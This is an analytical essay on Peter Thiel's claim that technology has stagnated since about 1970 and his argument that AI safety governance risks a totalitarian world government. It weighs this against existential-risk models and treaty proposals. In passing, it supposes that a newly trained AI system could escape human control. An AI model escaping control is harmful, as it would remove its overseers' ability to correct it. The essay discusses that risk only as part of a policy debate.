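# Peter Thiel on Technological Stagnation and His Opposition to AI Safety Governance

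## What Thiel means by technological stagnation

Peter Thiel is a German-born American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made the first outside investment in Facebook, and founded the venture-capital firm Founders Fund. Since 2011 he has argued that technological progress outside computing has slowed badly since about 1970. Since 2023 he has also warned that people frightened of new technology, including AI, may accept a single world government that promises to protect them from it. This puts him at odds with much of the work on AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and oversight bodies that steer how people build and use AI. Many people in both fields worry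 about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Thiel's disagreement with them starts from his view that technological progress has slowed.

### The claim

Thiel claims that technological progress has slowed, though he sometimes talks as if it had stopped. Vator printed the opening statements from his 2013 debate with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in which Thiel gave his "basic claim" as deceleration since the 1970s in every area outside computers, then denied that energy had seen any meaningful innovation. He usually contrasts bits, meaning computing and software, with atoms, meaning the physical world of energy, transport, medicine and building. Ngo and Nixon, who collected his statements from some two dozen essays and interviews, quote a milder version of the claim, that there has been "enormous innovation"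 in bits and "somewhat less" in atoms. He is fairly consistent about when the slowdown began. He told the podcast host Eric Weinstein that the story of progress still seemed intact in 1968 and was somehow over by 1973.

### The evidence of "The End of the Future"

Thiel made the case most fully in "The End of the Future", an essay in *National Review* in October 2011. He measures progress against the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s, beginning with travel. Speeds had risen for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to cars and jets, until the supersonic airliner Concorde retired in 2003 and the trend reversed. The next year, he debated Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and said that, counting airport security, Americans were back to roughly the travel speeds of 1960 (Barnett, 2012, *Transcript*). Top speed is a narrow measure of progress, however. The investor Tomasz Tunguz replied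 that passenger miles flown in the United States had grown eighteen-fold since 1960 and that jets had become safer. Both men can be right, because planes stopped getting faster while far more people came to use them.

Thiel blames slower travel partly on expensive fuel, which he attributes to a failure of invention. In real terms, oil cost more in 2011 than during the crisis of 1979–80. President Nixon had promised full energy independence by 1980, while President Obama was promising one-third oil independence by 2020. Environmentalism and worries about the spread of weapons had held back nuclear power, which its promoters in 1954 expected to be "too cheap to meter". But the price of oil also depends on cartels, wars and demand, so it is a poor measure of engineering progress. Thiel also thought dirty coal might be the alternative to expensive oil, because he expected wind and solar to stay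 much more expensive. He was wrong about solar, as panels have since become far cheaper.

His farming figures are better suited to showing a slowdown, because they compare growth before and after the supposed break. Grain yields rose by 126 percent between 1950 and 1980 but by only 47 percent in the three decades or so that followed, so annual growth fell from about 2.8 percent to about 1.3 percent. Tunguz replied that American corn yields had risen by 250 percent and wheat yields by 200 percent, but long-run totals like these are compatible with a slowdown partway through.

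The medical evidence is mixed, and Thiel concedes that innovation in medicine "has not stalled completely". In 1970 Congress promised victory over cancer within six years, but four decades later victory looked further off. Drug companies had few potential big sellers in development. Life expectancy for American men rose from 67.1 years in 1970 to 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010, so the gain slowed slightly, from 4.7 years to 3.8. Because these figures start in 1970, they compare only two halves of the stagnant period and cannot show whether progress slowed when it began. As evidence against stagnation, Tunguz cites the more than ten-thousandfold fall in the cost of sequencing a genome, but sequencing is a tool and Thiel is asking about cures.

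Thiel also uses economic data as an indirect measure of overall progress in science and technology. He reasons that advances should make people richer unless something offsets the gain, so if people have not grown richer, the advances were probably small. By his figures, the median American income rose 10 percent after inflation between 1973 and 2011, and the mean rose 29 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year. Health care and other benefits added 0.2 percentage points a year. If official statistics understated inflation by 0.9 points a year, the average worker gained nothing. He explains the slow growth as progress in computers roughly offset by failure in energy.

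Thiel told Schmidt that wages rose sixfold from 1932 to 1972 and that the median then went flat. But 1932 was close to the bottom of the Great Depression, which makes any later gain look large. His own figures also complicate his argument, because the mean grew almost three times as much as the median. Part of the typical worker's stagnation therefore comes from how the gains were distributed, which need not have anything to do with the pace of invention. Thiel treats inequality as a secondary issue.

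Thiel uses wages to gauge progress because he thinks hardly anyone can judge it directly. In a passage reproduced in Growth Matters' blog post *Peter Thiel* (2011), he says that a field now takes half a lifetime to master, and asks who could then weigh nanotechnology against cryptography, superstring theory and "610 other disciplines". The people who can judge a field work in it, and so have reason to praise it. This is a fair worry, but it also applies to Thiel's own view, since an outsider cannot easily confirm that a field such as cancer research is going badly.

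### Flying cars, and two kinds of progress

The thesis became famous through a Founders Fund slogan, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." The 140 characters were the maximum length of a Twitter post. The New Yorker's 2011 profile of Thiel, *No Death, no taxes*, quotes the slogan as the opening of the firm's online manifesto, *What happened to the future?* Bruce Gibney signed the manifesto, and Ngo and Nixon note that Thiel was not its main author, though he has often repeated the line.

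Gibney's argument is also narrower than Thiel's. He says venture capital stopped making money because investors turned in the late 1990s from transformative companies to trivial ones, such as a messenger service that brought chocolate bars to the office. He shares Thiel's wider complaint, noting that putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000, a price that had hardly changed since the 1960s. But he dismisses the idea that the internet is exhausted.

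Economists have questioned whether flying cars are worth having. Joshua Gans, quoted by Econlib, doubts that they could provide quick, unconstrained travel in cities. Thiel said in a radio interview that flying cars may be a bad idea, but that it is remarkable how few of the things people once imagined have arrived outside computing.

Thiel sets out the theory behind his complaint in his book on start-ups, *Zero to One*. An excerpt, *Peter Thiel's The Challenge of the Future* (Thiel, 2014), distinguishes copying things that work (going from 1 to n), such as building a hundred more typewriters from one, from making something new (going from 0 to 1), such as building a word processor. Across a whole economy he calls copying "globalization" and inventing "technology", and he divides modern history accordingly. The century up to 1914 had plenty of both. From the First World War to 1971, when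 Henry Kissinger went to China to reopen relations, technology advanced rapidly while globalization stalled. Since 1971 globalization has been rapid and invention limited, mostly to information technology.

The distinction matters to him because he thinks copying alone eventually reaches a limit. He argues that if China doubles its energy production with existing technology, it doubles its air pollution, and that if every Indian household lived as Americans do, with today's tools, the result would be environmental catastrophe. The distinction also lets him set aside the enormous gains in poor countries, which Schmidt had put first in his own case for technology. Thiel told him that those countries have "zero need for innovation", since they can copy. The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?* objected that he never considers whether the frontier might be moving east. The objection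 is reasonable, because his argument rests so heavily on American wages.

### Did progress slow?

Total factor productivity is a more direct measure than wages. It is the output left unexplained after accounting for growth in labour and capital, and economists treat its growth as a rough index of technological change. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* presented the American figures alongside the essay. Growth averaged 1.9 percent a year in the 1960s, 0.9 in the 1970s, 1.1 in the 1980s, 1.3 in the 1990s and 0.7 in the first decade of this century. Productivity doubles in about 37 years at the 1960s rate, but takes about a century at the rate of the 2000s. The figures fit Thiel's claim well, including the partial recovery during the internet boom of the 1990s.

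More recent figures are better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.2 percent a year for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, using data through the last quarter of 2025. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates 2.7 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, well above trend. But output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so comparing these rates with the 1.9 percent of the 1960s doesn't show that the stagnation is over. The rates are also volatile. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* gives an annual rate of 0.3 percent for the first half of 2025 and 4.9 percent for the third quarter. In *How Progress Ends*, discussed in the Claremont Review of Books (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey forecasts that the recovery will fail,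 with a "productivity plateau" and a slump.

In 2012 Schmidt objected that Thiel had misread the cause of the wage figures. He said the decades up to 1972 were golden because America enjoyed a demographic dividend, as China did at the time of the debate. Since then, he argued, an ageing population, entitlement spending and bad government had dragged the country down, though people also lived longer and grew richer. Thiel replied that this conceded his point. If politics decides how well people live, he said, then technology is no longer much of a driver, since a strong enough technology would overpower a mediocre government. The reply works well in a debate, but it weakens wages as evidence about technology, because Thiel had allowed that other factors might offset technology's effects and Schmidt had just named several.

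Andreessen objected to the contempt for Twitter. Free, instant public messaging to the whole world would have astonished anyone in the age of the telegraph. GDP largely misses this sort of gain because it counts what people pay for. Thiel replies to such cases that "change and progress are not synonyms". He says that email transformed communication but takes so much time that it made people only moderately more productive, and that information technology shows up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The email example has some force, but the appeal to the statistics is weaker because the objection is that they leave out gains like Twitter's.

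Andreessen also argued that progress in bits should lead to advances in other industries, because cheap communication lets inventors in different fields find one another and combine what they know. He added that great inventions tend to look like toys at first, and said that J.P. Morgan declined to invest in Ford because he considered cars playthings for the rich. Thiel had anticipated this second argument in his opening statement, where he said that people mocked the Wright brothers because flight was strange, but joke about phone apps because the apps are small.

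In the Hoover Institution's *Peter Thiel and Andy Kessler on the state of technology and innovation* (2013), Andy Kessler made a related argument that innovation comes in waves and that a new one was about to begin. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) similarly treats the 1970s as the start of an economic readjustment that may precede renewal. Thiel had conceded in 2011 that prosperity might lag behind invention, but he thought 38 years was a very long lag. The optimists' position is hard to refute because any period of slow innovation could be the trough before a wave.

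### Why it slowed

A reader can accept that progress slowed and still reject Thiel's account of the cause. Thiel himself is less sure of the cause than of the slowdown. In a filmed interview for the Hoover Institution, he said he always hesitates over the "why" question because the slowdown has more causes than are needed to explain it.

Thiel most readily blames regulation. He told Schmidt that the government has "outlawed technology": getting a new drug past the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) costs $1.3 billion, supersonic jets are too noisy to be legal, and nobody may build nuclear plants. In his view, talent goes into computing because it is still legal, and a software company needs perhaps $100,000 to start. He doubts that the polio vaccine would be approved today, and he suspects the FDA of holding back biotechnology worldwide. But in 2011 he surprised a Reason writer by insisting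 that the state "can successfully push science", citing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

Thiel partly blames institutions that have become too cautious. Researchers who are good at writing grant applications, he argues, have displaced the eccentrics who made discoveries, and funders reward small, safe steps. Failure in a field then discourages people from entering it, which leads to more failure. He says no sane parent would now steer a child towards nuclear engineering.

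He also allows that in some fields the easy discoveries may be gone, and mentions particle physics, where new colliders find few new particles. The best-known evidence for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors measured progress per researcher and found it falling in almost every field they examined. To keep doubling the density of transistors on a chip at the usual pace, the industry needed more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

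That result fits poorly with regulation as the explanation for stagnation. Chips are central to the one area Thiel thinks the government left alone, and even there each step took far more effort than the last. The two explanations are harder to separate in medicine. Peter Robinson, who interviewed Thiel at Hoover, cited "Eroom's law" (Moore's law backwards), by which the price of a new biotech drug doubles every seven years. Stricter approval and harder biology would both raise that price.

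Thiel also attributes slower growth to a shift in the work people do, an explanation that doesn't depend on regulation or a shortage of ideas. Farming and manufacturing were easy to automate, so they shrank as a share of the economy, and most people now work in jobs like nursing, teaching and waiting tables, which look much as they did a century ago. Productivity growth of 5 percent a year in manufacturing adds three percentage points to overall growth when manufacturing is 60 percent of the economy and one point when it is 20 percent. On this account, overall growth can fall even if no industry becomes less inventive, so a fall in national productivity growth is weaker evidence that invention slowed.

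When he has to choose a single explanation, though, Thiel chooses fear. He told Robinson that science and technology have come to feel like a trap, and his main example is nuclear weapons. In his account, progress continued after 1945, but about 25 years later people realized they could blow up the world twenty times over and asked what the point was. He sees the same fear in debates about AI, climate change and research on dangerous viruses. He finds the fear understandable but still calls the slowdown a catastrophe.

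Virginia Postrel, a writer on technology and culture, had already disputed the history behind this. In a 2014 article excerpted in Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (2014), she argued that mid-century Americans were anxious too. *Time* warned in February 1961 that automation was eliminating jobs, and at least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* featured threatening or runaway computers. If fear was common while progress was fast, fear alone cannot explain why progress slowed. Thiel's idea of a delayed reaction could answer this objection, since fear may take decades to affect laws and habits. But an explanation that allows a twenty-five-year delay is very hard to test, and almost any other postwar change could be made to fit the slowdown with the same delay.

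## Why Thiel fears stagnation more than AI

Thiel accepts that AI is dangerous. He considers stagnation the greater danger because he expects a society without growth to turn on itself. He has never set the argument out formally, but pieced together from *Zero to One* and his interviews it runs roughly like this:

1. Democratic politics, public budgets and the middle class all depend on economic growth.
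2. Without growth a society becomes zero-sum, so that one group can gain only at another's expense, and in time it turns violent or authoritarian.
3. AI is the only large source of technological progress today.
4. People should therefore accept the risks of AI.

The conclusion needs a further assumption, which Thiel rarely spells out: that AI would prevent more harm by restoring growth than it might cause.

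### Growth and the middle class

Thiel gave his fullest recent account of these views in June 2025 to Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist who hosts a podcast for *The New York Times*. Thiel defines the middle class as the people who expect their children to do better than they did. Once that expectation collapses, he says, America is no longer a middle-class society, though it might survive in another form, perhaps as a feudal society.

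Institutions have also made promises they can keep only if the economy grows. In The Harvard Salient's *interview with peter thiel* (2026), he names budget deficits, student debt and the overproduction of PhDs. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he said American student debt had grown from $300 billion in 2000 to around $2 trillion. A borrower whose income doubles in 35 years can manage a debt that would ruin someone whose income takes a century to double. Governments also need growth to manage their debts. Thiel defines technology as doing more with less, and he told The Spectator that without it politicians can only choose between runaway deficits and "extremely cruel rationing".

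He also expects stagnation to make inheritance matter more. In a fast-growing economy, most wealth has yet to be created and newcomers can earn it, but in a stagnant one the surest way to be rich is to inherit money. The economist Thomas Piketty, who shares little of Thiel's politics, made a similar argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014).

Thiel's evidence on inequality is weaker. He told The Harvard Salient that inequality rose only slightly between 1945 and 1968 and far more during the stagnation, which he acknowledges is a correlation. But he told The Spectator that American inequality rose more under Bill Clinton than under any other postwar president, and blamed globalization. The Clinton years included the internet boom, when productivity growth partly recovered. If inequality rose fastest in some of the best years for growth, slow growth is unlikely to be its main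 cause.

### From rivalry to conflict

Thiel bases his argument that slow growth leads to violence on the work of René Girard, a French literary theorist who taught at Stanford when Thiel was a student there. Girard held that people mostly do not know what to want, so they copy the desires of others. When two people want something they cannot share, the person being copied becomes a rival. Each then grows more convinced that the prize is worth having because the other wants it, and the contest escalates until the prize hardly matters.

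Thiel also argues that economic growth relieves rivalry because people can pursue new things and get ahead without taking from anyone. At the end of *Zero to One*, he considers four possible futures for humanity, borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: repeated collapse and recovery, a lasting plateau, extinction, and a takeoff to something far better. Most people expect the plateau, with poor countries catching up and everyone then living much as Americans do now. Thiel thinks it would not last because competition for limited resources would lead to conflict, and with modern weapons a global conflict could end in extinction. He therefore sees takeoff as the only good outcome and new technology as the only way to reach it.

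Girard's theory supports this less well than it seems to. If people want things because others want them, greater abundance will not satisfy them, because even an economy that produces more cars for everyone cannot increase the number of people who come first. Rich and fast-growing societies are full of status contests, which Thiel has spent much of his career warning founders about.

The interviewer for The Harvard Salient raised a different difficulty, citing the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that innovation itself would destabilize capitalism because the groups it threatened would unite against it. Thiel replied that technology doesn't solve everything, but that many problems get worse when people can advance only by taking from one another. This claim is plausible, and much milder than a prediction of violence.

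Some historical evidence supports him. *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (Friedman, 2005) argues from American and European history that rising living standards make people more tolerant and more committed to democracy, and that stagnation does the reverse. Friedman treats the Great Depression in America, which brought the New Deal, as a major exception. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examines more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies and finds that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 percent after financial crises. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, which suggests that sudden crashes do more political damage than slow growth. Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and is still peaceful and democratic.

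Thiel himself has given a reason to expect less violence. He told The Spectator that communism and fascism were youth movements, and that today's ageing countries do not have enough young people to repeat them. He said an old society might still get its own communism or fascism, but a "very low-energy" version. His prediction that stagnation leads to authoritarianism could still hold, but it is harder to see how stagnation would end in a war of extinction.

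### AI as the last source of growth

Thiel told Douthat that society should take "a lot more risk" in almost every field. His main example was dementia, where he said researchers had made no progress in 40 or 50 years because they kept backing the same failed theory. He applies the same reasoning to politics. According to The Nation (2025), he knew supporting Donald Trump in 2016 was a gamble but considered it necessary because he thought only a radical shake-up could end the stagnation.

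Thiel was more restrained about AI. He compared it to the internet of the late 1990s, which he credited with adding perhaps 1 percentage point to annual growth for 10 to 15 years. Compounded, that would make the economy about 10 to 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. He was not sure this would be enough to end the stagnation. He would have preferred progress on many fronts, including trips to Mars and a cure for dementia, but he would take AI if it was the only progress available. Six months later he told The Spectator that without another source of growth "we would be out of our minds not to take it."

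Thiel doubts that a lack of intelligence is what holds progress back. He told Douthat that Silicon Valley is fixated on IQ and assumes that enough smart people will solve anything. In his view, the world has had plenty of smart people and still stagnated, so either the remaining problems have no solution or society is bad at using unconventional minds. He added that if AI is clever only in a conformist way, it may not have the kind of cleverness that matters. Douthat asked whether AI might then entrench stagnation, like a Netflix algorithm turning out endless passable films. Thiel called that a real risk but still preferred AI to nothing.

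This doubt weakens his case for AI. He told The Harvard Salient that biotechnology and nuclear power already have a decent number of good ideas, and that the hard part is getting them past regulators. If a reactor takes fifteen years to build instead of two, a machine that designs better reactors mostly adds to the number of designs waiting to be built.

He has also changed his mind about what AI does to workers. In *Zero to One* he argued that computers complement people instead of replacing them. PayPal, for instance, caught fraud by having software flag suspicious payments and human analysts judge them. He wrote that replacement by computers was "a worry for the 22nd century." By December 2025 he thought AI was probably more of a substitute for labour than a complement. He told The Spectator that a few large companies might capture most of the gains, and that AI would have "a zero sum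 feel to a lot of people." He wants growth because it lets ordinary people expect a better life, but if the gains from AI go mainly to the owners of a few companies, GDP could rise while the middle class he describes continues to shrink.

### What had changed by late 2026

AI has since advanced much faster than the comparison with the internet suggested. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, Live Science, 2026). In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). These results count against Thiel's worry about conformity,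 since a system that could only repeat what experts already believe would not have found them. But intelligence is more likely to be the bottleneck in mathematics than in any other field, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or permit, and a computer can check it.

Progress on paid work bears more directly on growth. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent. The internet of the late 1990s made freelancers easier to hire, but it did not do their work. An AI that can do two-fifths of such projects may have a larger economic effect than Thiel estimates.

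The physical economy has changed much less. In medicine, one of the more concrete results is still small. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug discovered and designed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. Over twelve weeks, lung capacity improved in patients on the highest dose and declined slightly in those on placebo. The trial had only 71 patients, and larger trials take years even when AI speeds up the design of a drug. This fits Thiel's view that trials and approvals slow medicine more than a lack of ideas does.

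AI's main effect on energy so far has been to raise demand. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) projected that data centres would more than double their electricity use by 2030. Thiel told The Spectator that this could push up prices, because regulation makes it hard to build new supply. Demand from data centres has helped nuclear power a little. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a Three Mile Island reactor that its owner plans to restart, but restarting a reactor from the 1970s is not the kind of progress Thiel wants.

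The national figures are ambiguous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports annual productivity growth of 2.2 percent for the current business cycle, 0.7 points above the previous cycle's rate and not far from the extra point Thiel expected. But the cycle began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. New technologies also tend to take time to affect productivity statistics, and the big jump in AI's ability to do paid work came only in 2026.

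Thiel seems to have changed his mind slightly about stagnation. According to an AI-assisted summary of his interviews on the website CEO Interviews, he told the publisher Mathias Döpfner in September 2026 that he had done so "to some extent". He still thought progress in the world of atoms had slowed since the 1970s, but noted that people now argue over whether AI is advancing too quickly. The summary gives no new growth estimate to replace the 1 percentage point. His advice has not softened, however. In October, *Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* (Seyfferth, 2026) quoted him rejecting any pause in AI development and calling for the accelerator to be pressed as hard as possible.

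### Weak AI and strong AI

Thiel's case depends on AI being powerful enough to matter but not powerful enough to be very dangerous. He used a version of this point against Elon Musk. Thiel told Douthat that Musk had predicted America would have a billion humanoid robots within ten years. Thiel replied that Musk then need not worry about the budget deficit, because growth would take care of it. Musk kept worrying, which suggested to Thiel that Musk had not thought the prediction through or did not fully believe it.

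The same reasoning creates a problem for Thiel. He told The Spectator that AI is probably not big enough to solve the deficit. If so, AI will not prevent the failure of the budgets and promises he worries about, and accepting its risks will only slow the decline somewhat. If AI is much more powerful than that, it could end the stagnation, but then it is no longer like the internet of the 1990s, and he needs much better reasons for treating its dangers as tolerable.

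Thiel came close to raising this problem on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2024. In the partial transcript *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he says regulators left computers alone because they were "mostly inert" and what happened on the internet mostly stayed there. He adds that AI might cross into the physical world, and that people would then fear it as they fear dangerous drugs. But AI would also have to cross into the physical world to cure diseases or build power stations.

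AI may reach a level where it is powerful enough to restore healthy growth but still stays under control. Thiel has not argued that it is likely to stop there, and some of the people building it are less confident. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a slower pace so that safety work could catch up, and that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. AI could also do enormous harm while adding almost nothing to GDP, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

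Thiel also concedes that stagnation may have kept people alive. He told Rogan that if hypersonic weapons and small reactors had kept improving at the old pace, "the whole world would be blown up", or might have been. He called the slowdown "partially protective", although he thinks it has deeply deranged society. If he believes this, he cannot treat faster progress as the safe choice, and he doesn't quite do so.

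### Weighing delay against extinction

How bad delay is compared with disaster depends partly on whose future counts. Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, and said that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again, Thiel said yes, then added that he wanted people to solve their problems radically, even by making the human body immortal. Commonweal attributed the silence to "a peculiar and particularly zealous faith in progress" rather than any wish to see people die. That reading seems fair, because Thiel went on to describe transforming humanity.

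Bostrom, whose four futures Thiel borrowed, had already compared delay with extinction in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that if humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would mean losing at least a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

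Thiel can resist in two ways. He can argue that stagnation is more than a delay, because it leads to war or because it might become permanent under a world government. The claim about war depends on the link between slow growth and conflict, for which his evidence is thin. He could also reject the weight that Bostrom gives to people who do not yet exist. In a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considered only people now alive, who will die of age or disease unless medicine improves dramatically. On that basis he found that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting, though he often favoured a short pause before full deployment. Thiel has long invested in research on ageing, so this argument suits him better than the one about budgets.

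Economic models of growth and risk also give Thiel some support. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, 2024) assumes that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk then depends on how long people stay at each level, so moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the exposure. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it never ends. The paper also argues that as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. With good policy, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

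This is probably the best theoretical support for Thiel's position, but it comes with conditions he may not like. The fall in risk depends on governments giving up some consumption for safety, which in AI would probably mean some of the regulation he opposes. The benefit of speed also depends on where the danger comes from. Much of the worry about AI concerns danger that comes from each new step, such as the first training of a system that could escape control. Taking those steps faster does not reduce the total risk, and it increases the risk if haste makes people less careful at each step.

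In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that raises consumption but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life today at about six times a year's consumption, so the society should at least start. When it should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, the society should continue for 40 years, after which people would be about 55 times richer but would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. In another case, where the benefit fades faster, it should stop after four or five years, with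 a total risk of about 4 percent.

Thiel's own growth estimate justifies only a small risk in this model. If AI adds only 1 percentage point to annual growth, a society should use it only if the yearly risk of extinction is below one-sixth of a percent, or about 1 in 600. Thiel therefore needs either a much higher growth estimate or a good reason to think the risk is very small. Jones finds much larger risks acceptable if AI also greatly reduces deaths from disease, since it makes little difference to the person who dies whether the cause was cancer or AI. But that argument requires AI to produce cures, and Thiel doubts that intelligence alone can do that.

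## The argument that AI safety leads to a one-world state

Thiel also resists limits on AI because he expects people who are frightened of new technology to accept a world government, which would then stop technological progress everywhere. This argument, which he made in the last third of his 2025 interview with Douthat, doesn't depend on how much AI adds to growth. In *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, d'Ancona quotes him calling "one-world governance" the "default political solution" to existential risks.

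Thiel told Douthat that people want a United Nations with real enforcement power to control nuclear weapons. For AI, he said, they want compute governance, which means controlling AI by tracking or limiting the chips and data centres that train and run it. He thinks this would take a world government that logs every keystroke, so that nobody can program a dangerous AI. He wondered whether such a government would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

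### One World or None

Thiel takes his model from *One World or None*, a short film of 1946 that presented international control of atomic energy as the only alternative to destruction. He discusses it in *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the November 2025 issue of the religious magazine *First Things*. The essay follows the Antichrist, in Christian tradition a tyrant who rules the world shortly before its end, through four works of fiction. Thiel and Wolfe find him in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), where he rules through superior science. They argue that nuclear weapons made people too afraid of science for him to rule that way. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), the villain fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the terrified superpowers form a world government.

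Thiel thinks fear explains how the Antichrist could take over the world, which older stories don't explain well. In stories from the 1900s by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, the Antichrist wins the world with hypnotic speeches. In *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview from October 2024, Thiel suggested that a modern Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to save people from it. By Armageddon he means catastrophe through technology or war, including runaway AI. He says the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3. The verse warns that sudden destruction will come just when people are talking of peace and safety, but it doesn't mention the Antichrist. Thiel doesn't object to peace or safety, but he thinks people will give up far more for them when the alternative is Armageddon.

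Thiel regards "One world or none?" and "Antichrist or Armageddon?" as the same question. He prefers the religious wording because it makes both options sound bad, which pushes people to look for a third. Thiel and Wolfe answer "Neither" and put their hope in new miracles and technologies. They don't describe any institution to deal with the dangers.

Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions an unidentified force, the katechon, that holds back the Antichrist. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, looked for it in politics. Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* traces Thiel's interest to a 1996 lecture by the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who said Schmitt's greatest failure was mistaking Hitler for the katechon. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* objects that René Girard's work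 exposes the violence behind political order and so cannot be used to sanctify it.

Thiel is wary of the idea too. In *Political Theology*, a 2024 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, he said that anti-communism was the katechon of the Cold War but turned into a project for governing the world after 1989. He concluded that whatever restrains the Antichrist may become the Antichrist. An authority that holds back dangerous AI could change in the same way, but so could a government that builds powerful AI to resist such an authority.

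### The argument without theology

Thiel's religious language makes his argument harder to discuss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can debate a regulation in good faith. He adds that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That resemblance is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false. Lichtenberg also overstates how much of Thiel's latest essay is about regulators. The essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

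Without the theology, the argument runs like this:

1. World government is the default answer to existential risk.
2. Enough fear of catastrophe could persuade nations to accept one.
3. A government strong enough to prevent the catastrophe would be totalitarian and would halt technology.
4. It could be permanent, because no rival state would be left to defeat it or to shelter people who escaped.
5. AI safety advocacy makes such a government more likely.

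*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives Thiel's case in secular form and adds his economic premises about stagnation and growth. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it funds much AI safety work.

Thiel doesn't need any of these steps to be certain, since even a small chance of permanent tyranny would be serious. But the chances multiply, so if each of the first four steps had even odds given the ones before, the chance of all four happening would be one in sixteen.

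### Is world government the default answer?

Thiel's main evidence is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from simple materials. Bostrom argues that civilization could then survive only with extremely effective policing and global governance, and he sketches a tag for everyone to wear, with cameras and microphones that transmit to monitoring stations. The surveillance state Thiel describes is therefore in the paper, but Bostrom's claim is conditional. He doesn't say that the urn certainly contains a black ball, and he counts global tyranny among the risks of preparing for one.

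The treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is closer to current policy debates. They believe that any project that builds superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone, so an agreement that left out a major country would fail. They would put advanced chips under international monitoring, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban the publication of research on more powerful AI methods, and have states destroy a rogue data centre if its owners refused to stop. This is global compute governance, but the states that signed the treaty would keep their own armies, courts and taxes, and its inspectors would count chips without reading what people type.

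Thiel's remark about keystrokes is more convincing if AI methods keep improving. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous system needs fewer chips, so the legal limit has to fall and could eventually cover ordinary computers. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research partly to prevent this, but policing ideas is more intrusive than policing data centres. A long ban would therefore be harder to keep narrow than a short one.

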